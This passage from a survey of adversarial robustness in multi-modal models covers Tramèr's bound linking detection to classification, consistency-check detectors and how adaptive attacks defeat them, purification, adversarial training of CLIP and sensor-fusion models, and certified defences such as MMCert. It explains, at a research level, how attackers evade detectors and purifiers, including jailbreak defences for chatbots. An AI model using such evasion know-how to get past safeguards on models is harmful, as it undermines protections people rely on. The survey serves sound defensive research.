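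Tramèr's result is still a good way to check whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr gives the example of a detector claimed to reach 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. This would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. The implied classifier would need enormous computing time but no additional training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, so the claim should be about as surprising as a breakthrough in classification.

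He applied the test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known one. One paper claimed at least 75% at a Euclidean distance of 2.9 on CIFAR-10, but the best classifier reached 30% at half that distance. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. Another had passed an adaptive test on MNIST with a perturbation budget larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. No detector can be robust at that distance, so the attack must have been too weak.

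Certified defences, whose accuracy figures are proven, fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

The same test can be applied to Multi-Shield, whose attacker changes only the image. With the classifier C1, Multi-Shield refused or mislabelled 7.3% of clean images and gave a wrong label for 8.2% of images under a standard attack. If no attack could cause more wrong labels, it would be robust in Tramèr's sense on at least $100-7.3-8.2=84.5\%$ of images. That would imply a classifier with 84.5% robust accuracy at 4/255, above the 79% that Tramèr cites. The comparison is loose, because CLIP learned from far more data than the classifiers he considered. But it was enough reason to doubt that Multi-Shield could refuse or correctly label 91.8% of attacked images, and that figure fell to 20.4%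 in the adaptive test.

The lip-synchrony check can't be assessed like this, because an AUC alone doesn't give a usable bound on robust accuracy.

### A separate budget for each modality

Tramèr's proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. With several modalities, a suitable choice is the largest change relative to its budget:

$$d(x,x')=\max_i \frac{\lVert x_i-x'_i\rVert_p}{\epsilon_i}.$$

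An attack is within all its budgets exactly when this distance is at most 1. The distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so the theorem still applies, with every budget halved. If a detector is robust to simultaneous changes of 8/255 in the camera image and 0.3 metres in the position of each LiDAR point, then a classifier exists that is robust to simultaneous changes of 4/255 and 0.15 metres. Text is an exception in practice. If the budget is one replaced word, half of it allows no replacement, so the theorem guarantees no robustness to attacks on the text.

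The theorem still holds for single-source attacks, but its conclusion is no longer surprising. If the defender knows that only the camera can be attacked, a classifier can ignore the camera. On KITTI, the models that Yang and colleagues built without the attacked modality still scored above 90% for cars.

The proof no longer holds if the attacker may change any one modality and the defender doesn't know which. Suppose the attacker changes the camera image and the detector rejects the input. Because the defender doesn't know that the image is the modality to repair, the search for a nearby acceptable input may change the LiDAR data instead. The result then differs from the clean input in both modalities, and a detector designed for single-source attacks has no guarantee for such inputs.

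The conclusion can also be false, because perfect detection is sometimes possible where reliable classification is not. Suppose a speaker says either "yes" or "no", and both the sound and the lips make it clear which. The attacker can entirely replace either the sound or the lips, but not both. A detector that refuses to answer whenever the two disagree will never give a wrong answer. A classifier that must always answer can't be this reliable, because "yes" in the sound and "no" on the lips could come from an attack on either.

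Tramèr compares his theorem to error-correcting codes, and the comparison also fits cross-modal checks. Two copies of a message are enough to detect one error, but correcting it takes three. The odd-one-out network needs a third modality for the same reason. Cross-modal checks may therefore avoid Tramèr's barrier, but only if something prevents the attacker from changing both modalities.

### When a second modality makes the attack harder

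A second modality can make an attack harder when the attacker can't change that modality, when its sensor is physically separate, or when fooling the model and passing the check require opposite changes.

Inputs that an attacker leaves untouched help protect a model only if the system compares them with the altered input. *SoundBreak* (2026) tested attacks that change only the sound. One attack succeeded 96% of the time against a model with three modalities on AVQA, a collection of questions about videos. The model's average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.85, so a drop in confidence would have been a poor warning of the attack.

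Even then, the attacker can influence one side of the comparison, because a network computes it from the attacked modality. If the attacker changes the sound but not the picture, SyncNet's vector for the lips stays the same, but its vector for the sound may change. The recogniser and SyncNet are separate networks, so a change to the sound could in principle cause a recognition error while barely changing SyncNet's vector.

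How much the check costs the attacker depends on how closely the two aims conflict. For small changes to one modality, a rough calculation is possible. Let $g$ be the direction in which the model's loss rises fastest and $h$ the direction in which the suspicion score rises fastest, with an angle $\theta$ of at most 90° between them. A change of length $\epsilon$ can raise the loss by $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert$. If it must not raise the suspicion score, the most it can achieve is

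$$\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\sin\theta .$$

Two unrelated directions among 3,072 pixel values are almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.02, and the attacker loses about 0.02% of the effect. The loss rises to 56% at a cosine of 0.9 and to 100% if the directions are identical. Real networks are not linear, so these figures are only a guide, but they show why one more condition often weakens an attack only slightly.

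The attacker's two aims, changing the system's output and passing the check, conflict most directly when the output and the check depend on the same reading. In late fusion, the camera's box may contribute to the output and also be compared with the LiDAR's box. An attacker who moves the camera's box away from the real car also moves it away from an accurate LiDAR box. A check that uses a separate network doesn't create this conflict. The conflict also disappears if both sensors have the same gap in what they measure, as in the frustum attack, where the camera image can't show that a distance is false.

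An attacker who can change the second modality can also restore the agreement by altering it to match the first. Separate sensors make this harder. To deceive a camera and a LiDAR separately, the attacker might have to paint an object and aim a laser at the same place at the right time. But a single object can affect both sensors, as the altered traffic cone of Cao and colleagues did. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) concerns attacks on models that combine visible and infrared images, and cites a 2023 physical patch that targets both kinds of camera.

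Separation also depends on where the attacker gets in. Someone with access to the computer that combines the sensor data can change all of it, however far apart the sensors are. A chatbot user likewise controls both the picture and the text.

### Two readings of one image

Multi-Shield, Argos and the comparison of boxes with outlines all take two readings from the same photograph. The attacker has to change that photograph to attack the model at all, and the change reaches both readings. Because there is no second sensor to deceive, one perturbation within one budget can affect all the evidence.

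Multi-Shield's captions are out of the attacker's reach, but they carry no information about the particular photograph.

Only the third advantage remains, and it depends on how differently the two networks respond to a perturbation. They may have different weaknesses, which would make a shared error harder for the attacker to find. But both can be wrong in the same way, and nothing outside the photograph would reveal the error. Carlini and Wagner make a similar point about detectors that are themselves neural networks, arguing that it is not surprising if an attacker who can fool one network can fool two.

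VALD compares altered copies of the image, which makes the check somewhat unpredictable if the attacker can't know the exact alterations. The results from 2017 suggest that this unpredictability matters. Blurring every image the same way didn't increase how much an aware attacker had to change the image, but random variation inside the classifier did. Since that variation was in the network, not the image, it is uncertain how far the result applies to VALD.

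### Which detectors have faced an adaptive attack

The table lists the main detectors from the preceding sections. "Partly" means the testers accounted for some of the detector's design in their attack but did not target all of it.

| Detector | What it compares | Adaptive test | By whom, and main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lip synchrony | Sound and lips | No | Ma and colleagues changed both, but aimed only at the recogniser |
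| MATCH | Clinical notes and measurements | No | Wang, Park and colleagues aimed only at the text model |
| Odd-one-out network | Three modalities | Yes | Yang and colleagues, its developers, one modality at a time |
| CARLO | A box and the laser light passing through it | Partly | Hallyburton and colleagues, with frustum attacks |
| Shadow-Catcher | An object and its shadow | Partly | Its developers, by analysis; Hallyburton and colleagues, with frustum attacks |
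| 3D-TC2 | The current scan and earlier ones | No | You and colleagues left ghosts in successive frames to future work |
| Boxes and outlines | Two models' readings of one image | Yes | Chen and colleagues, its developers |
| Argos | An image and redrawn versions | Partly | Kiani and colleagues, its developers, without targeting the redrawn pictures |
| Multi-Shield | A classifier's label and CLIP's | Yes | Villani and colleagues, its developers |
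| GeoDetect | An image's vector and clean ones | Yes | Its developers; also Vashagh and Razavi-Far, on its four measures |
| Response profiles | Similarities to 70 captions and clean profiles | Yes | Vashagh and Razavi-Far, its developers, without giving the attack's settings |
| PIP | Attention patterns and clean ones | No | Its developers aimed only at the model |
| VALD | An image and altered copies | No | Kadvil and colleagues used an attack that survives cropping, but none aimed at the detector |
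| FlowGuard | Predictions from text, image and both | Yes | Yeon and colleagues, its developers, without counting attacks that both succeeded and avoided an alarm |

The developers of six detectors ran an adaptive test, which is a better record than the detectors Carlini and Wagner examined in 2017 had. But almost all of the thirteen defences of 2020 had undergone such a test and still failed, so the robustness figures from these tests are best read as upper limits. The table names an outside tester for only three detectors. One of those teams, Vashagh and Razavi-Far, was comparing GeoDetect's measures with its own method, so it had little incentive to make GeoDetect's measures look robust.

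Three of the fourteen compare separately recorded or measured modalities: the lip-synchrony check, MATCH and the odd-one-out network. They could benefit most from a second modality, but none has been tested against an attacker who both knows the check and can change more than one modality.

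## Cleaning the inputs and training on attacked ones

Detecting an attack does not give a system the correct output, which a vehicle in traffic still needs. Input cleaning and adversarial training both try to produce that output despite the attack. Input cleaning repairs the input, while adversarial training makes the model more robust by training it on attacked inputs.

### Simple transformations

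The simplest cleaning methods blur, crop or compress an image before the model sees it. Like VALD, they rely on perturbations being fragile, but they give the model a single altered image instead of comparing several.

If $T$ is the transformation, the protected system computes $f(T(x+\delta))$ instead of $f(x+\delta)$. An attacker who knows $T$ can follow the gradient through both $T$ and $f$ and find a perturbation that survives the blur. This is probably why blurring did not hinder the aware attacker in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

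Each modality can have its own cleaner. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes a method that cleans each sensor's data before fusion, so that a patch in one sensor's data can't corrupt the combined features. The survey also describes BlueSuffix, which pairs an image cleaner with a text cleaner to protect chatbots from jailbreaks.

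### Rebuilding features from clean examples

Tian and Xu of the University of Rochester cleaned features instead of raw inputs. In *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (2021), they first measured how easily an attacker can fool a model that recognises events, such as someone playing a cello, from six seconds of sound and one video frame. The model turns each modality into a vector of 512 numbers, joins the two vectors and classifies the result. They attacked the sound, the picture or both with FGSM, PGD and MIM (an iterative method that carries momentum from one step to the next), using a budget of 0.06 for each modality.

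On AVE, a collection of videos in 28 event categories, the fusion model recognised 70.40% of the 402 clean test clips. When FGSM altered only the picture, accuracy fell to 24.88%. A model that used only the sound recognised 29.85%, so the fusion model would have done better without the picture. Under the stronger PGD and MIM attacks, the fusion model's accuracy fell to 11.44% and 10.20%.

This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that combining camera and LiDAR makes a model more robust to single-source attacks, but the two teams used different baselines. Wang and colleagues compared their fusion model with one that had only the attacked sensor, while Tian and Xu compared theirs with one that had only the clean modality. Against Wang and colleagues' baseline, fusion helped on AVE too, because a model that used only the attacked picture scored 17.66%.

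Tian and Xu's defence has two parts. One is a memory bank for each modality, which stores features from clean training videos. When a new clip arrives, the system tries to rebuild its features by adding up a few stored ones. Let $f$ be the features of one modality, $M$ the matrix whose columns are the stored features and $c$ the amounts of each to use. The system solves a Lasso problem, which in its usual form is

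$$\min_{c}\;\tfrac12\lVert f-Mc\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert c\rVert_1 ,$$

and takes $Mc$ as the cleaned features. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second keeps the number of stored features small. Tian and Xu set $\lambda$ to 0.1. They then averaged the cleaned and original features, which worked better than using the cleaned ones alone.

Suppose the bank holds a violin feature $(1,0)$ and a flute feature $(0,1)$, and an attacked violin clip has the features $(0.90,\,0.08)$. The solution is $c=(0.80,\,0)$, which removes the trace of flute, although averaging brings half of it back. If a stronger attack produces $(0.90,\,0.60)$, the solution is $(0.80,\,0.50)$ and most of the false flute remains. The bank removes what doesn't resemble clean features, so a perturbation that imitates the clean features of another class gets through.

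The other part of the defence, the dissimilarity constraint, applies during training. Tian and Xu added the cosine similarity between sound and picture features to the training loss, so the model learns to make them less similar. They reasoned that each modality's features would then form tighter clusters, one for each class, and that an attacker would have to move a clip's features further to reach the wrong cluster.

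The table gives accuracy on AVE under FGSM, in per cent.

| Model | Clean | Sound attacked | Picture attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion, undefended | 70.40 | 40.55 | 24.88 | 8.71 |
| With dissimilarity constraint | 70.90 | 57.21 | 25.37 | 21.39 |
| With memory banks | 71.39 | 44.78 | 28.11 | 10.95 |
| With both | 71.39 | 58.21 | 29.35 | 26.62 |
| Picture only | 65.17 | 65.17 | 17.66 | 17.66 |
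| Sound only | 29.85 | 1.24 | 29.85 | 1.24 |

The full defence did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs. When one modality was attacked, however, it did slightly worse than a model that lacked that modality, and the same was true on the other two datasets, MIT-MUSIC and Kinetics-Sounds. Identifying the attacked modality and ignoring it would therefore have helped more than cleaning the inputs.

The dissimilarity constraint helped almost entirely against attacks on the sound, so it may have led the model to rely more on the picture. Tian and Xu proposed a score to expose defences that look good by neglecting one modality. It adds clean accuracy to the average accuracy over the three attacks, then subtracts the same sum for the undefended model. The penalty is mild on AVE, though, because dropping the sound lowers clean accuracy by only about five points. Under MIM, the picture-only model scored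 11.43 even though it isn't a real defence, compared with 18.74 for the full defence.

The constraint also works against consistency checks, which need the modalities' features to agree on clean inputs. When Tian and Xu instead trained the model to make sound and picture features similar, its accuracy on AVE under an attack on the sound fell to 35.82%, below the undefended model's. A defender who wants both protections could keep the check in a separate network, as the lip-synchrony detector does.

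It is unclear whether the attacks on the defended model followed the gradient through the memory banks. The algorithm that solves the Lasso problem is differentiable, so an attacker who knows the defence could do this.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is an image generator that learned to remove noise from pictures in small steps. Diffusion purification uses it as a cleaner:

1. Add random noise to the attacked image. With $z$ for the noise and $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the result is

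$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;z .$$

2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise step by step.
3. Give the cleaned image to the classifier.

With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, a budget of 8/255 is about 0.063. If $\alpha=0.9$, the perturbation shrinks to 0.060 per value, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as much. The noise hides the perturbation but doesn't cancel it. Most of the cleaning happens when the diffusion model redraws the picture from patterns it learned on ordinary images, which don't include adversarial perturbations. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, but too much erases details that the classifier needs, such as the arrow on a road sign.

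Attacking such a system is awkward because its output is random and calculating the gradient through the whole chain of denoising steps takes a lot of memory. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey of 50 papers, describes how Kang and colleagues avoided the memory problem when attacking DiffPure, a well-known image purifier, by splitting the chain into segments and calculating the gradient one segment at a time.

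Noise can't be added directly to words as it can to pixel values, so text purifiers use other methods. The oldest of the three in the survey hides some of the words and has a language model fill the gaps. If an attacker has replaced "today" with "tonight" and "tonight" is among the hidden words, the model may restore "today". MaskPure hides words at random and repeats the process several times. DiffuseDef instead adds noise to the vectors that the text encoder produces, removes it, and combines several such results.

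The only multi-modal purifier in the survey, CoDefend, protects chatbots that accept pictures. It has two parts that are trained together: an image cleaner, which takes the attacked picture and an instruction to remove the perturbation, and a component that generates a prefix for the user's prompt. CoDefend needs a small set of attacked images for training but no access to the chatbot's parameters. CoDefend reports large gains in robustness when chatbots describe pictures or answer questions about them, including against attacks it wasn't trained on.

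According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose search ended in May 2026, nobody has tested any of the four with an attack that follows the gradient through the purifier, as Kang and colleagues did for images. Alotaibi and Ahmed left out at least one defence, DiffCAP, that was a borderline case under their selection rules, so their finding covers these four and not every purifier for text or multi-modal models. The gap is still serious because many defences have failed such tests.

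### Training against every combination

Adversarial training solves two problems at once. The inner one finds the most harmful change to each training example, and the outer one adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to keep the resulting loss low. With $k$ modalities and a set $A$ of those under attack, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_k} L\big(f_\theta(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_k+\delta_k),\,y\big)\Big],$$

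subject to $\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\epsilon_i$ for the modalities in $A$ and $\delta_i=0$ for the rest. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data.

Solving the inner problem takes a lot of compute. Ordinary training takes one forward and backward pass through the model per example. A ten-step PGD attack adds ten more, so training on an attacked version takes eleven. There are also $2^k-1$ possible choices of $A$, or 3 for two modalities, 7 for three and 31 for five. With three modalities, training on every combination plus the clean version would take 78 passes per example. The odd-one-out model needs fewer because it trains on only one attacked version per modality.

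Training only on joint attacks, which can change every modality at once, is a shortcut that does little to train the model to rely on a modality that is still clean. In theory, a model that withstands every joint attack would also withstand every single-source attack, because a joint attack may leave a modality unchanged. But an attack algorithm returns only one perturbation per example, and that perturbation usually changes every modality.

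### Hardening one sensor can weaken another

Wang and colleagues tested both approaches on models that draw boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists in driving scenes, mostly from the Waymo collection. They trained some models on attacked camera images, some on attacked LiDAR points and some on both. They measured success by mean average precision (mAP), which ranges from 0 to 1.

Training on attacked images made the models much less robust to attacks on the LiDAR. Training on attacked LiDAR points usually made them less robust to attacks on the camera, though by a smaller amount. Wang and colleagues call these effects cross-channel externalities. Perhaps a model trained on attacked images relies less on the camera and more on the LiDAR, so an attack on the LiDAR does more harm.

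Part of the effect may be that the models got worse. Training on attacks that could change the whole image lowered the early-fusion model's mAP on clean Waymo scenes from 0.361 to 0.200. A model that finds so few objects without an attack will score low under attack too. Training on attacked LiDAR lowered clean mAP only to 0.301, and its side effects were also milder.

The training often failed even against attacks on the sensor it was meant to protect. Early fusion became less robust to image attacks, except very strong ones, which defeated every model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the trained models drew boxes far larger than the cars. Restricting the training attacks to the area inside the cars' boxes reduced the damage. To save time, the researchers also trained with a single-step attack but tested with PGD, which may have contributed to the poor results.

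Training on attacks against both sensors at once removed many of these side effects but improved robustness only slightly. Early fusion withstood attacks on the whole image or the whole LiDAR scan somewhat better. But every model trained this way was less robust than the original model to LiDAR attacks confined to the cars' boxes, which are closer to what someone could do on a road. The original results therefore only partly support Li and colleagues, who present joint training as the countermeasure to cross-channel externalities.

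### Cheaper training for sound and video

The inner problem takes even more computation for video, because the attacker can change every frame and every stretch of sound. In *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training on Kinetics-Sounds, a collection of 15,516 ten-second clips of human activities.

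They began with two stronger attacks. One targets features that stay much the same throughout a clip, such as the look of a guitar, so that the perturbation works on all frames. The other pushes the features of sound and picture apart. They chose this because, among four existing attacks, those that fooled more unfamiliar models also left sound and picture less similar. Combined, the two attacks had a success rate of 95.2% across eight audio-visual models, seven of which the attacker had no access to. They also fooled VideoLLaMA2, a general-purpose model that answers questions about videos, on 74 of 100 clips, compared with 41 for the best earlier attack.

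The link between success and dissimilarity favors consistency checks, since attacks that carry over to other models seem to disturb the agreement that a check measures. An attacker who knew of a check could stop trying to push the features apart, or try to bring them closer together, but the attack would presumably succeed less often.

Their training method saves time by using the fact that neighbouring frames are similar. It divides a clip into segments, picks a few frames from each, calculates one perturbation for them and applies it to the whole segment. A curriculum varies the difficulty in cycles. Each cycle begins with few attack steps, few sampled frames and nearly all of the fusion layer active. Later in the cycle, the attacks take more steps and use more frames, and training randomly switches off more of the fusion layer. The aim is to stop the model from specialising in one kind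 of attack.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues then attacked the trained models with full access to their parameters. Methods that trained on attacked clips beat those that didn't, including Tian and Xu's defence, by 10.9%. The new method beat the runner-up, a certified training method by Yang, Wei and colleagues, by 2.28% on average. In a separate test of the curriculum on one model, switching off 20% of both frames and parameters improved the defence by 3.8% over ordinary adversarial training, and varying the share along a cosine curve added another 1.4%.

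The lead of 2.28% is hard to interpret. Both methods were tested on the combined attack, but the new method had trained with that attack's objective, while standard adversarial training had used PGD. The paper also doesn't report accuracy on clean clips after training, so the new method may have gained some of its robustness by lowering that accuracy.

### Hardening CLIP

CLIP's image encoder is a good candidate for adversarial training because many chatbots use it to process pictures, and a hardened version could protect them all. Retraining CLIP from scratch on attacked images would take a great deal of computation, so researchers instead fine-tune the already trained image encoder and leave the text encoder unchanged.

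*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes the two methods that most later work builds on. TeCoA, from 2023, attacks labelled images so that CLIP matches them to the wrong caption, then trains the encoder to match them to the right one. FARE, from 2024, needs no labels. If $h_\theta$ is the encoder in training and $h_0$ the original one, it solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\lVert h_\theta(x+\delta)-h_0(x)\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

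The attacker moves the image's vector as far as possible from its original position, and training moves it back. Since the new encoder's vectors stay close to the old encoder's, a chatbot built on the old encoder can in principle use the new one without retraining.

Researchers hope that robustness learned on one collection carries over to others. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracy over 15 collections that were not used in the fine-tuning. The original CLIP classified 62.54% of clean images correctly, but only 7.85% under a 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255. TeCoA raised accuracy under attack to 31.29% and FARE raised it to 30.86%, but TeCoA lowered clean accuracy to 53.58%.

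They also found a flaw in how TeCoA generates its training attacks, which use only one caption per class, such as "A photo of a dog". In a test on six kinds of animal, all the attacked pictures had become less similar to the original caption for their class, but only 64.8% had become less similar to richer descriptions of it. The figure fell to 28.6% when they also compared separate parts of each picture with the descriptions. Their method, SAFT, therefore attacks the average of many descriptions written by a language model, after discarding those that stray from the class. Its accuracy under attack was on average at least 3.85% higher than that of earlier methods.

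Other recent work tries to recover the lost clean accuracy. The method in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) had an average clean accuracy 2.5% above FARE's but still below standard CLIP's.

A budget of 1/255 is very small, an eighth of the budget used against Multi-Shield. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports results at 4/255, with encoders fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet. The table shows percentage accuracy on Flowers102, a collection of flower photographs.

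| Encoder | Clean | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.43 | 0.00 |
| TeCoA, trained at 1/255 | 36.71 | 1.84 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 27.78 | 3.88 |
| FARE, trained at 1/255 | 48.04 | 0.03 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 41.01 | 0.62 |
| Original CLIP with counterattack | 64.48 | 27.99 |

On images of flowers, TeCoA had less than half of CLIP's clean accuracy and gained less than four points over CLIP under attack. The robustness it learned on Tiny ImageNet evidently transferred poorly to these images.

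The last row shows a form of input cleaning. The system adds its own perturbation to each image before classifying it, to undo the attacker's. The result is much better, but 27.99% is only an upper limit unless the attacker took this step into account.

### Compared with detection

The table lists two defences from this section alongside Multi-Shield and the odd-one-out model, which was also trained on attacked inputs. All figures are percentages. They can't be used to rank the defences, because the tasks, budgets and attackers differ.

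| Defence | Test and attack | Clean accuracy, without and with defence | Accuracy under attack, without and with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Shield (detection) | ImageNet, classifier I1, 8/255, adaptive | 70.9, 63.8 | 10.3, 17.4 |
| Tian and Xu (cleaning and dissimilarity constraint) | AVE, picture attacked with MIM | 70.4, 71.4 | 10.2, 14.4 |
| TeCoA (adversarial training) | Average of 15 collections, 1/255 | 62.5, 53.6 | 7.9, 31.3 |
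| Odd-one-out (adversarial training of the fusion stage) | EPIC-Kitchens, frames attacked, adaptive | 59.0, 61.5 | 0.1, 48.0 |

A lost point of clean accuracy means different things in different rows. With Multi-Shield, the system refuses to answer and a person can step in, whereas with TeCoA it gives a wrong label without warning. However, Multi-Shield's score under attack includes refusals, while TeCoA's counts only correct labels.

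Detectors and cleaners add computation to every input. VALD adds between about 0.1 and 21 seconds, a diffusion purifier runs its denoiser many times, and Tian and Xu's method solves two Lasso problems per clip. Adversarial training moves the extra computation to the developer, and an encoder fine-tuned with TeCoA runs as fast as the original. The training time can be moderate. Wang and colleagues trained their ordinary models for 300 passes through the data and their adversarial ones for only 25, using the single-step attack. A longer schedule took much more time without improving robustness.

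Detectors and models trained on attacks both have trouble with unfamiliar ones. PIP missed most attacks that were much weaker than those in its training data. Adversarially trained models tend to fail on attacks stronger than those they trained on. When trained at 1/255, TeCoA kept 1.84% accuracy on Flowers102 against attacks at 4/255, about half of what it kept when trained at 4/255. The kind of attack also matters. Wang and colleagues' models that had trained on whole-image attacks did badly when the attack was confined to the cars. Tian and Xu's defence doesn't learn from attacks, and its small gain for attacked pictures on AVE was almost the same under FGSM (4.5 points) as under MIM (4.2).

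A hardened image encoder will probably also read FigStep's written instructions as well as the original encoder does, because FigStep doesn't use small perturbations that the encoder could be trained to resist. FlowGuard stopped most FigStep attacks.

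## Proving that no small attack can change the answer

Researchers can test adversarial training and input cleaning only against known attacks. Certification proves that no attack within a given budget, even an unknown one, can change the model's answer. Most such proofs for multi-modal models use randomized smoothing, which runs the model many times on randomly damaged copies of the input and returns the most common prediction. A small attack can change only a limited share of those predictions.

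### Voting on random subsets

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) describes a system that classifies many copies of an image, each showing only a few randomly chosen pixels, and takes a vote. If an attacker has changed only a few pixels, most copies show none of them, so those votes are the same as for the clean image. On MNIST, the system was about 97% accurate when each copy showed 45 of the 784 pixels. For more than half of the digits, Levine and Feizi could prove that changing eight or fewer pixels would not alter the answer.

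*MMCert* extends this method, randomized ablation, to several modalities:

1. From the $n_i$ elements of each modality $i$, pick $k_i$ at random and hide the rest. An element can be a pixel, a video frame or a single sample of sound.
2. Give the remaining elements to the fusion model and record its label.
3. Repeat this $N$ times and output the most common label, $A$.
4. From the counts, calculate a lower bound $p_A$ on the probability that a random subset produces $A$, and an upper bound $p_B$ for the runner-up.

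Suppose an attacker modifies up to $r_i$ elements in modality $i$. The probability that a random subset contains none of them is

$$w=\prod_i \binom{n_i-r_i}{k_i}\Big/\binom{n_i}{k_i}.$$

The attack can affect only the remaining share of the votes, $1-w$. In the worst case, all of these switch from $A$ to the runner-up, so $A$ loses $1-w$ and the runner-up gains as much. Apart from a negligible rounding term, the answer is therefore safe if

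$$p_A-p_B\;\ge\;2(1-w).$$

The proof makes no assumptions about how the fusion model works. But the model has to recognise inputs that are almost entirely hidden, so the MMCert team trained it on inputs with at most 5% of their elements visible.

### A worked certificate

One of the two tests used RAVDESS, a collection of clips in which 24 actors speak with different emotions. The model had to choose among seven emotions. Each clip lasts 3.6 seconds and contains 108 video frames and 79,380 audio samples, of which MMCert keeps 5 frames and 1,000 samples. The table gives the required margin when the attacker changes the same number of elements in each modality.

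| Changes in each modality | Chance of avoiding the changed video frames | Chance of avoiding the changed audio samples | $w$ | Required margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.675 | 0.904 | 0.610 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.609 | 0.881 | 0.537 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.548 | 0.859 | 0.471 | 1.06 |

At eight changes, *MMCert* certified a correct answer for more than 40% of the test clips. At ten, it certified none. The experiments used only 100 votes per clip, and even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that every possible subset would produce the same label. At the paper's confidence level of 99.9%, shared among seven emotions, the lower bound from 100 unanimous votes is

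$$p_A=(0.001/7)^{1/100}\approx 0.915,$$

which is just short of 0.93. More votes would help, and the paper reports that certified accuracy rises with $N$. At twelve changes, however, the required margin exceeds 1, so no number of votes would be enough.

Adding or deleting elements does less damage than modifying them. With ten changes in each modality, certified accuracy stayed above 40% for additions and above 60% for deletions. Under the theorem, a modified element can turn a vote for $A$ into a vote for the runner-up, whereas a deletion only removes some of the possible subsets, so the required margin for deletions is $1-w$, or 0.46. For additions it is 0.78, the same as for eight modifications, which also left certified accuracy above 40%.

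These budgets are tiny for sound. At 22,050 samples per second, eight samples last less than half a millisecond. Even if the attacker left the video alone, MMCert could certify at most 54 changed samples with these settings, or about 2.5 milliseconds of sound.

### Why it helps to sample each modality separately

*MMCert* compared its method with randomized ablation on the same clips. For randomized ablation, it put video frames and audio samples into one list and kept 3,000 of the 79,488 elements, which gave both methods similar accuracy without an attack. With eight changes in each modality, *MMCert*'s method certified over 40% of the clips and randomized ablation certified none.

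With a single list, the defender can't choose how much of each modality to keep. Randomized ablation keeps about 3.8% of everything, which averages four video frames and nearly 3,000 audio samples. The number of video frames also varies from vote to vote, and about 1.6% of votes would have none. MMCert always keeps five frames and a third as many audio samples as randomized ablation. It therefore avoids all eight changed audio samples 90% of the time, against 74% for randomized ablation. It is slightly more likely to include a changed video frame, but it still avoids every change more often overall, 61% of the time against 54%.

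The gap between 40% and 0% exaggerates this advantage. Under the condition above, randomized ablation would need a margin of 0.919, but 100 unanimous votes can establish a margin of at most 0.915. With somewhat more votes, the method might have certified some clips too.

The other test used KITTI Road, in which the model marks the drivable road in a camera image with the help of a depth image. Each pixel gets its own vote and certificate. MMCert uses a statistical correction to keep the chance of even one false certificate below 0.1%, and abstains on pixels where the vote is too close. It outperformed randomized ablation on all three measures of certified quality at every combination of budgets tested.

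Here MMCert kept 9,000 camera pixels and 1,000 depth pixels from images of 465,750 pixels each. When the attacker could change more depth pixels than camera pixels, this nine-to-one split worked better than an equal one. A defender should therefore keep fewer elements from the modality that is easier to attack, as long as the model can still perform its task. But even with unlimited votes, these settings can't certify more than 31 changed pixels in each image. That is less than a six-by-six square, so a sticker on a nearby car could easily exceed it.

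### What the guarantee does not cover

MMCert's budget counts changed elements, regardless of how much each one changes. Turning a pixel from black to white counts the same as altering it faintly, and altering every pixel faintly exceeds the budget. FGSM and PGD, the attacks in most of the experiments described earlier, usually change nearly all the pixels or samples, so MMCert gives no guarantee against them.

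The method also needs a lot of computation, because each answer takes 100 runs of the model. A vehicle that processes ten scenes a second would need 1,000 runs a second.

MMCert protects the answer but does not detect attacks. If an attack stays within the budget and the clean input had a sufficient margin, the system gives the same answer as it would have without the attack. A close vote can mean that somebody has tampered with the input, but it can also mean that an actor's expression is ambiguous.

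### Faint changes to the image, added words in the text

To cover faint changes to a whole image, a defender can add random noise instead of hiding pixels. If $p_A$ is the share of noisy copies that receive a certain label, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, then a change of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ cannot reduce that share below

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\epsilon/\sigma\big).$$

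With $p_A=0.9$ and $\epsilon=\sigma$, the share stays above 0.61. This method does not work for text, because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds noise to the image and randomly replaces tokens in the text.

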